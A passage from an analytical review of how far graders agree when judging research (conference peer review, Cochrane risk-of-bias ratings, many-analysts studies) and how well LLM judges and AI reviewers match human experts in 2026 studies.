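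But the groups may have settled on the lowest rating for other reasons. The instructions said that a single substantial problem could be enough for a "no", which gave an advantage to the reviewer who had found one. Some reviewers may also have treated their individual ratings as a draft for the meeting, or become stricter as they learned to use the guide. The groups asked for a fourth reviewer in only two cases. Specialists who disagreed at first about whether a conclusion was justified could usually agree after talking, so their first ratings were not simply a matter of taste.

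### Soundness and value judgements

Conferences have far more data, but on broader criteria. In 2023, the program chairs of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, replaced the overall recommendation on the review form with two scores, one for soundness and one for excitement. They hoped soundness would be less noisy because its criteria are more specific and objective. Excitement is openly a value judgement. Soundness covers both checkable faults and conclusions that don't follow, so comparing agreement on the two scores cannot isolate agreement on interpretation.

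In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) analysed 3,847 submissions with three reviewers each. Reviewers agreed about as much on soundness (alpha 0.318) as on excitement (alpha 0.311), and the 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. Agreement was no lower on the single overall recommendation at EMNLP 2022, another conference in the field, where alpha was also 0.318.

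The claim that reviewers agreed more on soundness than on excitement is based on percent agreement. Rogers and colleagues reduced each score to positive or negative, counting soundness scores of at least 3 out of 5 and excitement scores of at least 3.5 as positive. Their percentages match the share of papers for which all three reviewers' scores were positive or all three were negative.

| | Soundness | Excitement |
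|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all papers | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Agreement on accepted papers | 77.3% | 37.1% |
| Agreement on rejected papers | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Alpha for positive or negative, all papers | 0.221 | 0.233 |

In its short summary of the report, ACL (2023) mentions that soundness has "considerably higher raw agreement" than excitement. Rogers and colleagues point to the accepted papers, where the figure for soundness is about twice as high, and take it as a sign that specific questions with objective criteria help. But the rejected papers show the reverse. (The gap there may be even wider, because the other two soundness figures imply about 33% for rejected papers, and the 37.4% is probably a slip.)

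Selection explains much of this. The chairs rarely accepted a paper for the main conference if a reviewer had found it unsound, and 88% of the papers there had three positive soundness scores. So most accepted papers were ones whose reviewers agreed about soundness. The chairs were less strict about excitement, and 39% of main-conference papers had one negative excitement score.

Skew explains why all three reviewers agreed more often on soundness than on excitement. Judging from the report's charts, about 73% of soundness scores were positive, compared with about 43% of excitement scores. Three reviewers scoring independently at those rates would all agree on soundness for 0.73³ + 0.27³ = 40.9% of papers and on excitement for 0.43³ + 0.57³ = 26.5%. Chance would thus give soundness a lead of about 14 points, but the observed lead is only 10. This is why alpha, which corrects for the skew,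 is slightly lower for soundness.

The scores may improve with practice, since Rogers and colleagues report a lot of confusion in the first year about what the scores meant. They also doubt that a conference should want high agreement on excitement, because a field where everyone is interested in the same thing would be stagnating.

The organisers of NIPS 2016 replaced the single score of earlier years with four, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, each from 1 to 5. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, compared pairs of reviewers who had both reviewed the same two papers. They counted a pair as agreeing if both reviewers gave the higher score to the same paper, and as disagreeing if they ranked the papers in opposite orders. Reviewers who score at random would disagree half the time. The method uses only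 the order in which each reviewer ranks the two papers, so it ignores how harsh the reviewer is.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the analysis on other data, reports that the rate of disagreement in the original analysis was between 0.25 and 0.3 on the four criteria. Reviewers did not clearly agree more on technical quality, which is partly checkable, than on novelty and impact, which are value judgements. But the sample may have been too small to show a modest difference. Few pairs of reviewers had two papers in common, so Shah and colleagues had only 513 to 572 comparisons per criterion from a conference with 13,674 reviews. The margin of error is at least 4 percentage points either way, almost as large as the whole range across the criteria.

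Shah and colleagues also discarded ties, where a reviewer gave both papers the same score. Ties made up more than 30% of the pairs on every criterion. Discarding them removes many of the close calls, so reviewers probably agree less than these rates suggest. The effect should be about the same for all four criteria, because each had a similar share of ties.

A more basic problem with the data from both conferences is that each reviewer scores a paper on every criterion, so a reviewer who likes the paper may mark it up on everything. At ACL, the soundness and excitement scores in a review had a correlation of 0.68. At NIPS 2016, reviewers also ranked their papers from best to worst, and the median of a reviewer's four scores ordered pairs of papers the same way as that ranking about 90% of the time. If the separate scores mostly repeat a general impression, agreement will look the same on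 every criterion, even if it would vary widely between criteria when reviewers judged each one independently. Rogers and colleagues give a more innocent explanation, that reviewers are unlikely to find unsound work exciting. Both effects are probably present, and either way the similar agreement figures are only weak evidence that the criteria are equally hard to agree on.

Goldberg and colleagues had much more data, though on the grading of reviews rather than papers. At NeurIPS 2022, they collected 24,638 evaluations of reviews, made by authors, reviewers and area chairs. The evaluators judged whether a review showed an understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its claims and gave the authors constructive advice. Judging support is close to interpretation, because evaluators must decide whether the reviewer gave reasons for their verdicts. Evaluators disagreed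 at a rate of about 0.3 on each of the four criteria. Each rate comes from at least 18,000 comparisons, so the lack of a difference is not due to a small sample.

In an experiment from the same project, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews to roughly three times their length without adding any content, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary. They showed 458 people either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher overall on a seven-point scale. On the five-point scales for the separate criteria, scores rose most for coverage (0.83 points) and least for understanding (0.25).

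Whether a review covers the required aspects is the most checkable of the four questions, since an evaluator could tick each aspect off a list. Yet the padding, which covered no additional aspects, raised the coverage score more than any other. The evaluators seem to have judged coverage by length instead of checking it, so using checkable criteria may not protect against bias.

### Looking up the facts of a medical trial

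People who write systematic reviews of medical trials also grade each trial on separate criteria, which are much narrower than those of conferences. In 2008, Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, released a tool for judging the risk that a trial's results are biased. Reviewers rate the risk as low, high or unclear in each of six domains.

Hartling, Bond and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, had two reviewers independently apply the tool to 107 trials of asthma drugs. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes near misses less than opposite ratings. Agreement was best on sequence generation (0.86), which concerns whether the investigators assigned patients to treatments by a properly random method. A reviewer can often settle this by finding a phrase such as "computer-generated list" in the methods section.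 Agreement was worst on selective reporting (0.40), which concerns whether the investigators left out outcomes they had planned to report. The 95% intervals for the two values do not overlap.

The same contrast appears in Hartling's first test of the tool, from 2009, on a more varied set of trials in children. Kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.74 across the domains, and Hartling and colleagues' verbal labels rated agreement lowest for selective reporting and highest for sequence generation. They attribute the improvement by 2011 to training, practice runs and decision rules written for the asthma review, and to the greater similarity of the asthma trials.

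Selective reporting is a checkable question too, so the contrast between 0.86 and 0.40 doesn't show that reviewers agree on checkable questions and disagree on interpretation. A reviewer who has the trial's protocol, the plan written before the trial began, can compare the planned outcomes with the published ones. But the protocol is often unavailable. One of the reviewers looked for protocols or similar documents for 42 of the trials, spent about 12 minutes on each search and found something for only 5. In 3 of those 5 cases, the new information changed the rating for selective reporting. Without a protocol, reviewers have to guess from the published paper, and people guess differently. The gap in agreement therefore mainly reflects whether authors usually print the needed information in the paper.

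The domain for other sources of bias shows how a shared rule can produce agreement on a judgement, even if the rule is questionable. The domain included whether a trial's sponsor might have influenced the results, which is hard to establish from a paper. Hartling and colleagues wrote their own rules for deciding this, and kappa for the domain was 0.52, higher than for selective reporting or missing data. But the ratings depended heavily on the rules. The share of trials rated at high risk of bias was 87% with the sponsor included and only 36% without it.

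The order is different for RoB 2, the tool's successor. Two small meta-analyses report agreement for each of its domains. In *The effects of suspension-supported training on dynamic balance capacity in stroke patients*, two reviewers agreed on the randomisation process for 7 of 12 trials and on the selection of the reported result for 11. In *The impact of continuous positive airway pressure combined with lifestyle intervention*, reviewers agreed on randomisation for 10 of 14 trials and on the selection of the reported result for all 14. Agreement was lower on randomisation in both, possibly because the RoB 2 domain covers more than sequence generation. Reviewers must also consider whether staff could have predicted the next patient's treatment and whether the groups differed suspiciously at the start.

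These two meta-analyses also show, in extreme form, the trouble with kappa on skewed ratings. For the selection of the reported result, the stroke paper gives a kappa of 0.00 even though 11 of 12 ratings matched. This happens when one reviewer rates every trial the same and the other makes a single exception. The paper on airway pressure gives a kappa of 1.00 for 14 matches out of 14, all of them "low risk", although kappa is actually undefined there because the formula becomes 0/0. A single mismatched rating thus separates the lowest label on the kappa scale from the highest. With so few trials, neither paper can show how well reviewers generally agree when using RoB 2, but together they are a good reason not to treat the order found with the older tool as a general rule.

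### How strong and how general the difference is

The table shows the main comparisons. The studies use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a study. The NIPS 2016 numbers are rates of *dis*agreement.

| Study | Criterion | Kind of judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malički and Mehmani, 107 manuscripts | Methods detailed enough to replicate | Opinion about something checkable | 60% |
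| | Data support the conclusions | Interpretation | 53% |
| | Statistics appropriate and well described | Checkable and interpretation | 52% |
| Haber and colleagues, 27 policy studies | Graph of the outcome over time | Checkable | alpha 0.59 |
| | Concurrent changes | Interpretation | alpha 0.15 |
| | Design suits the conclusion overall | Interpretation | alpha 0.16 |
| Hartling and colleagues, 107 trials | Sequence generation | Checkable from the paper | kappa 0.86 |
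| | Selective reporting | Checkable with the protocol | kappa 0.40 |
| Rogers and colleagues, 3,847 papers | Soundness | Checkable and interpretation | alpha 0.32 |
| | Excitement | Value judgement | alpha 0.31 |
| Shah and colleagues, 513–572 comparisons per criterion | Technical quality | Checkable and interpretation | 0.25–0.3 |
| | Novelty and impact | Value judgement | 0.25–0.3 |

In both cases where reviewers graded interpretation separately, their agreement on it was the lowest or close to the lowest of any criterion. The difference is large in the COVID-19 appraisal, but the appraisal covers 27 studies in a field where conclusions were unusually hard to draw, because governments introduced many policies at once while people were also changing their behaviour. The Elsevier sample spans all disciplines, but its difference in agreement between methods and conclusions is small enough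 that it could be due to chance. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that reviewers agree less about causal conclusions from messy observational data than about what a paper visibly contains. There is too little evidence to say the same of other kinds of conclusion, such as whether a benchmark result supports a claim about a new method.

The conference data do not support the broader claim that reviewers agree more on technical soundness than on value, but they don't refute it either, because reviewers' overall impression of a paper may have influenced their score on each criterion.

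It is also unclear whether the difference in agreement comes from checkability or from how narrow the question is. In the COVID-19 appraisal, the question about the graph is checkable, but it is also narrow, and a reviewer knows where to look. The question about concurrent changes is open-ended, because the reviewer has to think of everything else that might have affected the outcome. None of these studies compares a broad checkable question, such as whether a paper contains any wrong figures, with a narrow interpretive one, such as whether a particular result supports a given sentence. The NeurIPS committees' inconsistent ethics flags suggest that open-ended questions produce poor agreement even when part of the answer is checkable. Rubric items are usually narrower than the criteria on a review form, so graders might reach an alpha well above 0.15 on an interpretive item that names the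 rival explanation they should consider.

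## Agreement where AI writes or reviews research

In the studies discussed so far, people graded other people's research. Several projects from 2026 measured agreement where language models wrote, reviewed or graded the research. Their results depend heavily on what the graders had to decide and how the material was selected.

### Scientists grading criticisms of papers

Kim and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human ones by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the rest. The AI reviewers could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web.

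The scientists first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated the criticism's significance on three levels. If they found it at least marginally significant, they decided whether evidence or concrete reasoning supported it well enough. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist answered the same questions, so 908 criticisms have two ratings.

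| Question | Criticisms written by | Rated twice | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | People | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| | Both | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? | People | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| | Both | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | People | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
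| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| | Both | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Overall, the scientists agreed more often on correctness (85.8%) than on significance (59.9%). This is consistent with graders disagreeing more about value judgements, but the scientists rated significance on three levels and correctness on only two, so they were less likely to match on significance by chance.

For the human-written criticisms, agreement on significance is higher than agreement on correctness when measured by kappa (0.34 against 0.12), but much lower when measured by AC1 (0.43 against 0.81). This is because the correctness ratings are heavily skewed toward "correct", which can be reconstructed from the published figures. Scientists rated significance only if they had marked a criticism correct, so the 470 human-written criticisms with two significance ratings are the ones that both scientists marked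 correct. The two scientists agreed on the correctness of 481 of the 568 human-written criticisms, so they both marked only 11 incorrect and split on the other 87.

On average, a scientist marked a human-written criticism correct about 90% of the time. Two independent graders who did so at that rate would agree on 83% of cases. The observed agreement of 84.7% is barely higher, so kappa is close to zero. The significance ratings were spread over three levels, and independent graders would have agreed on only about 40% of them, so the observed 60.2% is clearly higher than chance. Under AC1, chance agreement is about 17% for correctness and 30% for significance, and correctness scores higher than significance.

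The scientists rarely agreed on which human-written criticisms were incorrect. Of the 98 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected 11. They agreed more often on the AI-written criticisms, where both rejected 25 of the 67 that at least one of them rejected.

A likely reason for this difference is that AI reviewers often made mistakes that a reader of the paper could check. In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The scientist rating that criticism pointed to the lines that describe the correction, which a second scientist who looked would also find.

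Other criticisms are much harder to mark as correct or incorrect. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The physicist who rated this agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, do not normally publish them. Correctness ratings in this study can therefore depend on more than checkable facts, and some of the 129 split ratings probably reflect disagreement about what a field should expect. The scientists also had no training session and were told to mark a criticism incorrect if they had "any slight doubt", and some people doubt more readily than others.

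Judging whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim is the question closest to interpretation. The scientists agreed on 88.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.86. Agreement is worse than for correctness by kappa and slightly better by AC1. The ratings are also even more skewed than those for correctness. The published figures imply that at least one scientist found the evidence insufficient for about 78 criticisms, and both did for about 8.

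However, the scientists were judging the evidence for reviewers' criticisms, not for papers' conclusions. They also judged it only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct and worth making, and people may demand less evidence for a claim they already believe. The result is a reason not to cite the 88% as proof that experts agree on what evidence supports, but it doesn't show that they disagree about conclusions.

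### Finding a fact and choosing the better report

Graders of AI-written research reports agree most on a task that leaves them little to interpret. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test how much relevant knowledge a report covers. They started from linked Wikipedia articles and wrote one rubric item for each link, which a report satisfies if it covers the relationship between the two topics. One item for a report on early dungeon-exploration computer games is about versions of the game *Hack* with graphical tiles. The report mentioned graphical tiles only in connection with a different game, so it did not satisfy the item.

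Two annotators independently labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and a rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.841. The annotators knew what to look for and were told to consider only what the report stated, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. They did not have to decide whether a statement was true or whether anything followed from it, so a report could satisfy every item and still reach a conclusion that its facts did not support.

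Agreement is much lower when experts choose between whole reports. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, each pair answering the same question. For each pair, at least three of 16 experts chose the report they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders, was 0.428. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%.

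Agreement, measured by kappa, was higher on law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues describe the first two as more verifiable and the last two as more subjective. If experts chose each side equally often, the kappas for law and the arts correspond to agreement on about 75% and 67% of pairs, a difference of only about 8 percentage points. Factors other than verifiability could also contribute to the difference. For example, the two reports on a legal question may have tended to differ more in quality than the two on an artistic one.

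The gap between 0.841 and 0.428 does not measure how much harder interpretation is than checking, because the two groups of graders had different tasks. The annotators for *DRBench Pro* labeled one report on one narrow item, whereas the experts compared two whole reports, including how useful they found them. Two experts may agree completely about which report has the better arguments but prefer different reports because one of them gives more weight to useful recommendations.

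The choice of reports also widened the gap. Lv and colleagues generated several reports per question, removed those with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or superficial reasoning, and kept only the two best. They wanted close comparisons because a model would learn little from easy ones. This removed many of the faults that experts would most readily have agreed on, and any checkable faults that remained were probably less obvious.

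A high kappa was easier to reach with the material in *DRBench Pro*. The agents it tested had average coverage scores of 32% to 57%, so satisfied and unsatisfied items were probably fairly balanced, whereas the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study said "correct" nine times out of ten. All 3,695 labels come from 12 reports, so they are a less varied sample than the same number of labels from more reports would be.

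Huang and colleagues also had three experts rate 72 whole reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. They averaged the three experts' ratings, so these results don't show how far the experts agreed with one another. The averages followed coverage closely. When the six reports on each question were ranked by overall quality and by coverage score, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.833. Stronger agents may both cover more and reason better. The experts may also have relied on coverage because it is the easiest thing to see in a long report, in which case their overall ratings would reward it whether or not the conclusions were sound.

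### Language models as judges

LLM judges do well on the same narrow items. Huang and colleagues compared three of them with the human labels using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each label equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect match. When they counted partially satisfied items as unsatisfied, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.893, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.865 and Qwen 3.8 Max 0.840. When they kept partially satisfied as a separate label, the scores fell to 0.806, 0.630 and 0.718, respectively. The judges could mostly tell whether a report contained a piece of knowledge, but were less reliable at telling whether it contained only part of that knowledge.

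Judges matched the experts much less closely on whole reports. Lv and colleagues tested GPT-5 on pairs of reports from their collection, and it chose the one most experts preferred about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring the reports with general rubrics written by people did no better than guessing (48.8%). Lv and colleagues then trained a model on the experts' preferences to write a rubric for each question, and the best version reached 65.7%.

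They treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any such model, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. That conclusion is too strong because the correct answer in the test was the majority choice of at least three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. If all pairs were equally difficult, each expert would have to choose the generally preferred report 83% of the time for experts to agree 71.4% of the time. A majority of three would then choose it 92% of the time, so a perfect model would score 92%. The limit is as low as 71.4% only if experts agree perfectly on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. The real limit is probably somewhere in between, which could leave a lot of room for better judges.

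A separate comparison by type of question shows that judges are not always most reliable on what can be checked. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 80 pairs of AI-written reports. For each pair, annotators chose one report or called a tie, both overall and on five separate dimensions. An evaluator built on GPT-5.5 then compared the same pairs with the same options.

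| Dimension | What it covers | Evaluator matched the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Depth of analysis, stated assumptions, valid inferences | 63 of 80 (78.75%) |
| Synthesis | Combining findings to answer the question | 58 of 80 (72.50%) |
| Readability | Organisation and clarity | 54 of 80 (67.50%) |
| Responsiveness | Meeting the requirements of the question | 52 of 80 (65.00%) |
| Evidence | Quality of sources and support for claims | 47 of 80 (58.75%) |

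Agreement was highest on reasoning, which includes whether inferences are valid, and lowest on evidence, where much of the work is looking things up. With 80 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the middle three could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-pair gap between reasoning and evidence.

These numbers compare a model with human labels, so they don't show how well people agree with one another on each dimension. The evaluator may have matched the annotators less often on evidence than on reasoning because they judged evidence differently. The evaluator looked up selected claims in the reports' cited sources, while the annotators may have relied more on how well sourced a report appeared. Ties could also explain the difference. The annotators called seven overall ties, and the evaluator matched none of them, so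 if the annotators called more ties on evidence than on reasoning, agreement on evidence would have been lower. A general preference for one report could also have raised agreement on reasoning, since the evaluator matched the overall preference in 69 of the 80 pairs.

Checking claims against their sources did not make the evaluator agree more often with people's overall preferences. It matched them on 69 of the 80 pairs whether or not Wu and colleagues let the checks affect its scores. With so few pairs, a small effect could go unnoticed. But if people's preferences had depended heavily on whether claims matched their sources, the checks should have made a visible difference.

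Wu and colleagues also tested whether judges detect deliberate changes in quality. They had 40 reports rewritten to be better, worse or about equally good, and people confirmed that the changes had the intended effect. The evaluator, which compares two reports side by side on most matters of reasoning, detected 32 of 40 improvements but only 19 of 40 degradations. A version that scored each report separately on the same criteria detected only 6 improvements and 14 degradations. Separate scoring was still more accurate than side-by-side comparison for changes to evidence, but less accurate for changes to reasoning. Wu and colleagues used these same reports to choose the threshold for calling a tie, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

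If this result holds up, it matters for training, because a judge that scores each report separately against a rubric may detect a worsened citation more easily than a worsened argument.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEER* that even with a precise rubric, an LLM judge may miss subtle logical leaps and misreadings that a specialist would catch. They therefore gave their judges a fixed list of 101 rubric items and task-specific guidance written by experts in each field for grading reports on 50 expert-level tasks. The fixed list stops a judge from choosing for itself what to look at. The guidance lists what an adequate report should contain, in statements that a judge can check against the text.

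With this guidance, the judge no longer has to work out which steps an argument needs, because an expert has already written them down. This turns part of interpretation into a checkable question. But it works only for the steps the expert thought of, and an agent may make a mistake that nobody foresaw.

Han and colleagues check facts separately by tracing each claim to a source, even when the citation appears in an earlier sentence. One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate these checks from interpretation. A report cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency in the laboratory, and later states that the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. Their system traces the second claim to the same source. But the source may report only the efficiency, and whether solar farms need less land also depends on whether anyone builds them with those cells.

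Kim and colleagues tested LLM judges on the same three questions as their scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness on 87.9% of criticisms, about significance on 56.7% and about evidence on 85.6%. The scientists had agreed with one another on 85.8%, 59.9% and 88.0% respectively, so Kim and colleagues describe the models' agreement with the scientists as at or near the human level.

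These figures are much less impressive because the ratings are skewed. By the same counts as before, the scientists called about 89% of the 908 criticisms correct, so a judge that marked every criticism correct would match a scientist about 89% of the time. A judge that always found the evidence sufficient would match about 93% of the ratings on that question. Even on significance, about 55% of all ratings in the study were at the highest level, so a judge that always gave that rating would do almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7. Percent agreement therefore can't show whether the model can pick out weak criticisms, though it may well be able to.

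### Agreement between models

A developer who uses several LLM judges may take their agreement as a sign that the grade is right. The criticisms that Kim and colleagues collected give a reason to doubt this. They compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper, and counted a pair as similar if both made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers. (An LLM judge did the comparing, and Kim and colleagues corrected the percentages for its error rate.)

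Part of this sevenfold difference arises because the AI reviews contained fewer criticisms. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, 1 of the 16 possible pairs is similar, or 6%. If they make eight each and share two, 2 of 64 pairs are similar, or 3%, although a quarter of each review overlaps in both cases. Multiplying each group's percentage of similar pairs by its average number of criticisms per review roughly corrects for this. An AI criticism then has about 0.9 similar criticisms in another AI review, and a human criticism has about 0.3 in another human review, so the AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much.

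The models also had identical instructions, which told them to put validity flaws first, so some of the overlap comes from the instructions, not the models. But LLM judges that produce a reward usually share a rubric too.

The overlap matters because agreement is convincing only if the graders could have made different mistakes. If three graders each get 15% of cases wrong independently, all three get the same case wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If they always fail on the same cases, they are all wrong 15% of the time, and three matching grades are no more informative than one. Kim and colleagues measured what reviewers notice, not how often they make the same mistakes, so LLM judges could fall anywhere between these extremes.

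The scientists' comments suggest that the models share some weaknesses. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that an AI reviewer did not know the norms of a field, as with the particle physics paper. The next, in 46, was that its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. The scientists most often praised statistical and methodological rigour (45 of 132 comments), and then reading the submitted code (28). One scientist said they rarely read code because it takes so much time. A panel of such models would be a useful check on code and statistics. But its members might all object to the missing details in the physics paper, and a physicist who disagreed with them would then appear to be the unreliable grader.

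Models do not always agree. Wu and colleagues had three models judge reports on 20 of their questions. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model ranked the research systems in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reversed its choice in 15% of comparisons when the two reports swapped places, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5, so its inconsistency probably caused some of the disagreement.

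AI and human reviewers agreed more on where a paper needed attention than on what was wrong with it. The three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point for only 46%. The scientists judged AI criticisms correct about as often whether or not a human reviewer had made the same point (84.4% when one had and 81.8% when none had, a difference small enough to be due to chance).

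## Why graders disagree more about interpretation

Both studies where reviewers graded interpretation separately found low agreement on it, but the gap between interpretation and the checkable parts was large only in the COVID-19 appraisal. Such a gap could have at least four causes. Graders may start from different assumptions or demand different amounts of evidence. One grader may have found a flaw that the others missed. Or the reports may be so alike that the agreement statistic is low even though the graders rarely disagree. The coefficients look much the same in each case, but a developer should respond to each cause differently.

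### One report and four kinds of disagreement

In an invented example, an agent compares two methods for telling whether a customer review is positive or negative. It tests them on reviews of films, restaurants and books. Method A classifies 86%, 91% and 88% of the reviews correctly, and method B classifies 84%, 89% and 86% correctly. The agent's report concludes that A generalises better than B.

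A grader who doubts the percentages can rerun the script, and anyone who runs it correctly will find the same two-point lead on each dataset. Graders have no such procedure for deciding whether A generalises better. One grader takes "generalises" to mean that A will do better on new reviews of films, restaurants and books, and accepts the conclusion. Another takes it to mean that A will do better on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as patients' comments about a hospital, and rejects the conclusion because all three datasets contain consumer reviews. If differing assumptions like these cause the disagreement, agreement should rise when the rubric specifies what the conclusion means, but change little when graders read the report more carefully. Graders from the same field should also agree with one another more than with outsiders.

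Two graders who agree on the meaning may still have different standards of evidence. One is satisfied because A won on all three datasets. The other wants to see ten, because if the methods were equally good, A would still win on all three by luck one time in eight. If such differences cause the disagreement, the stricter grader should be stricter about most reports with thin evidence, and the two should still rank the reports in a similar order. The harshness of individual reviewers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the 2014 NeurIPS scores, which gives some reason to doubt that this is the main cause. But those were overall scores, and the model used to analyze them would not detect a reviewer who is strict only about the number of datasets.

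A third grader opens the script and sees that the agent tried 40 settings for A and kept the best, but ran B only with its default settings, so A's two-point lead may come from the tuning. The other graders would probably accept this if someone told them, so sharing findings should reduce this kind of disagreement, mostly by lowering grades. This happened in the COVID-19 appraisal, where the groups usually settled on their lowest individual rating. Missed flaws probably affect grades for interpretation more than grades for narrow checks, because a flaw anywhere in the work could make a conclusion fail.

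Finally, the graders may rarely disagree, and kappa may be low only because most conclusions in the batch deserve the same verdict. Suppose that two graders each misjudge 5% of sound conclusions and 5% of unsound ones, independently of each other. They then agree on 90.5% of reports, however many of the conclusions are sound. If half are sound, kappa is 0.81. If the agent overclaims in nearly every report, as it did with A and B, and only 5% are sound, kappa drops to 0.45, though the graders are just as accurate. Kappa should rise again when they grade a more varied batch.

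This also happens with checkable components, so it can explain lower agreement on interpretation only if conclusions vary less in soundness than figures do in accuracy. It could still matter a good deal in training, which compares several reports by one agent on the same question. Those reports are likely to be more alike than the ones in most studies of agreement, so the published coefficients may overstate how much graders would agree in training.

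### Same data, different conclusions

Careful people can disagree about a conclusion without any of them making an obvious mistake. The best evidence comes from many-analysts studies, in which independent teams use the same data to answer the same question.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams of 61 analysts in total whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise nor their peers' ratings of the quality of the analyses readily explained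 the spread.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did something similar with brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gambles. Seventy teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was active in relation to some feature of the task, as described in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on this kind of research, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% across the hypotheses. Teams agreed least on a hypothesis to which 37.1% said yes, where two teams picked at random would give the same answer only about 53% of the time.

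The organisers of such studies may have chosen questions that were especially likely to divide people. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided this by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study with the original data, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 people. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts unanimously confirmed the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

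If every claim had been equally likely to hold up, five independent analysts would all have confirmed about 22% of them (0.74⁵ = 0.22). The real number is higher, so the disagreement must be concentrated in some of the claims. Study design seems to be one factor. Nearly half the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, which usually leave the analyst more choices. Self-rated expertise made no visible difference, but it varied little because most of the analysts rated themselves highly. The analysts had seen the original paper, which may have drawn some of them towards its approach.

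Graders disagree more about interpretation at least partly because they don't share the same assumptions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analysts study in epidemiology, describes how sociologists reanalysed the red-card study, identified four different interpretations of its research question, and blamed the question's lack of clarity for the varying results. The word "generalises" causes disagreement in the same way in the report on A and B. Researchers also seem to agree more when they have more common ground. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compares 38 analyses of brain-imaging data and reports higher agreement on hypotheses that earlier literature supported, although those effects may simply have been clearer.

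Expertise may matter more than either Silberzahn and colleagues or Aczel and colleagues found. The epidemiological study also mentions a second reanalysis of the red-card data, in which analysts had more similar results when their peers had more confidence in them.

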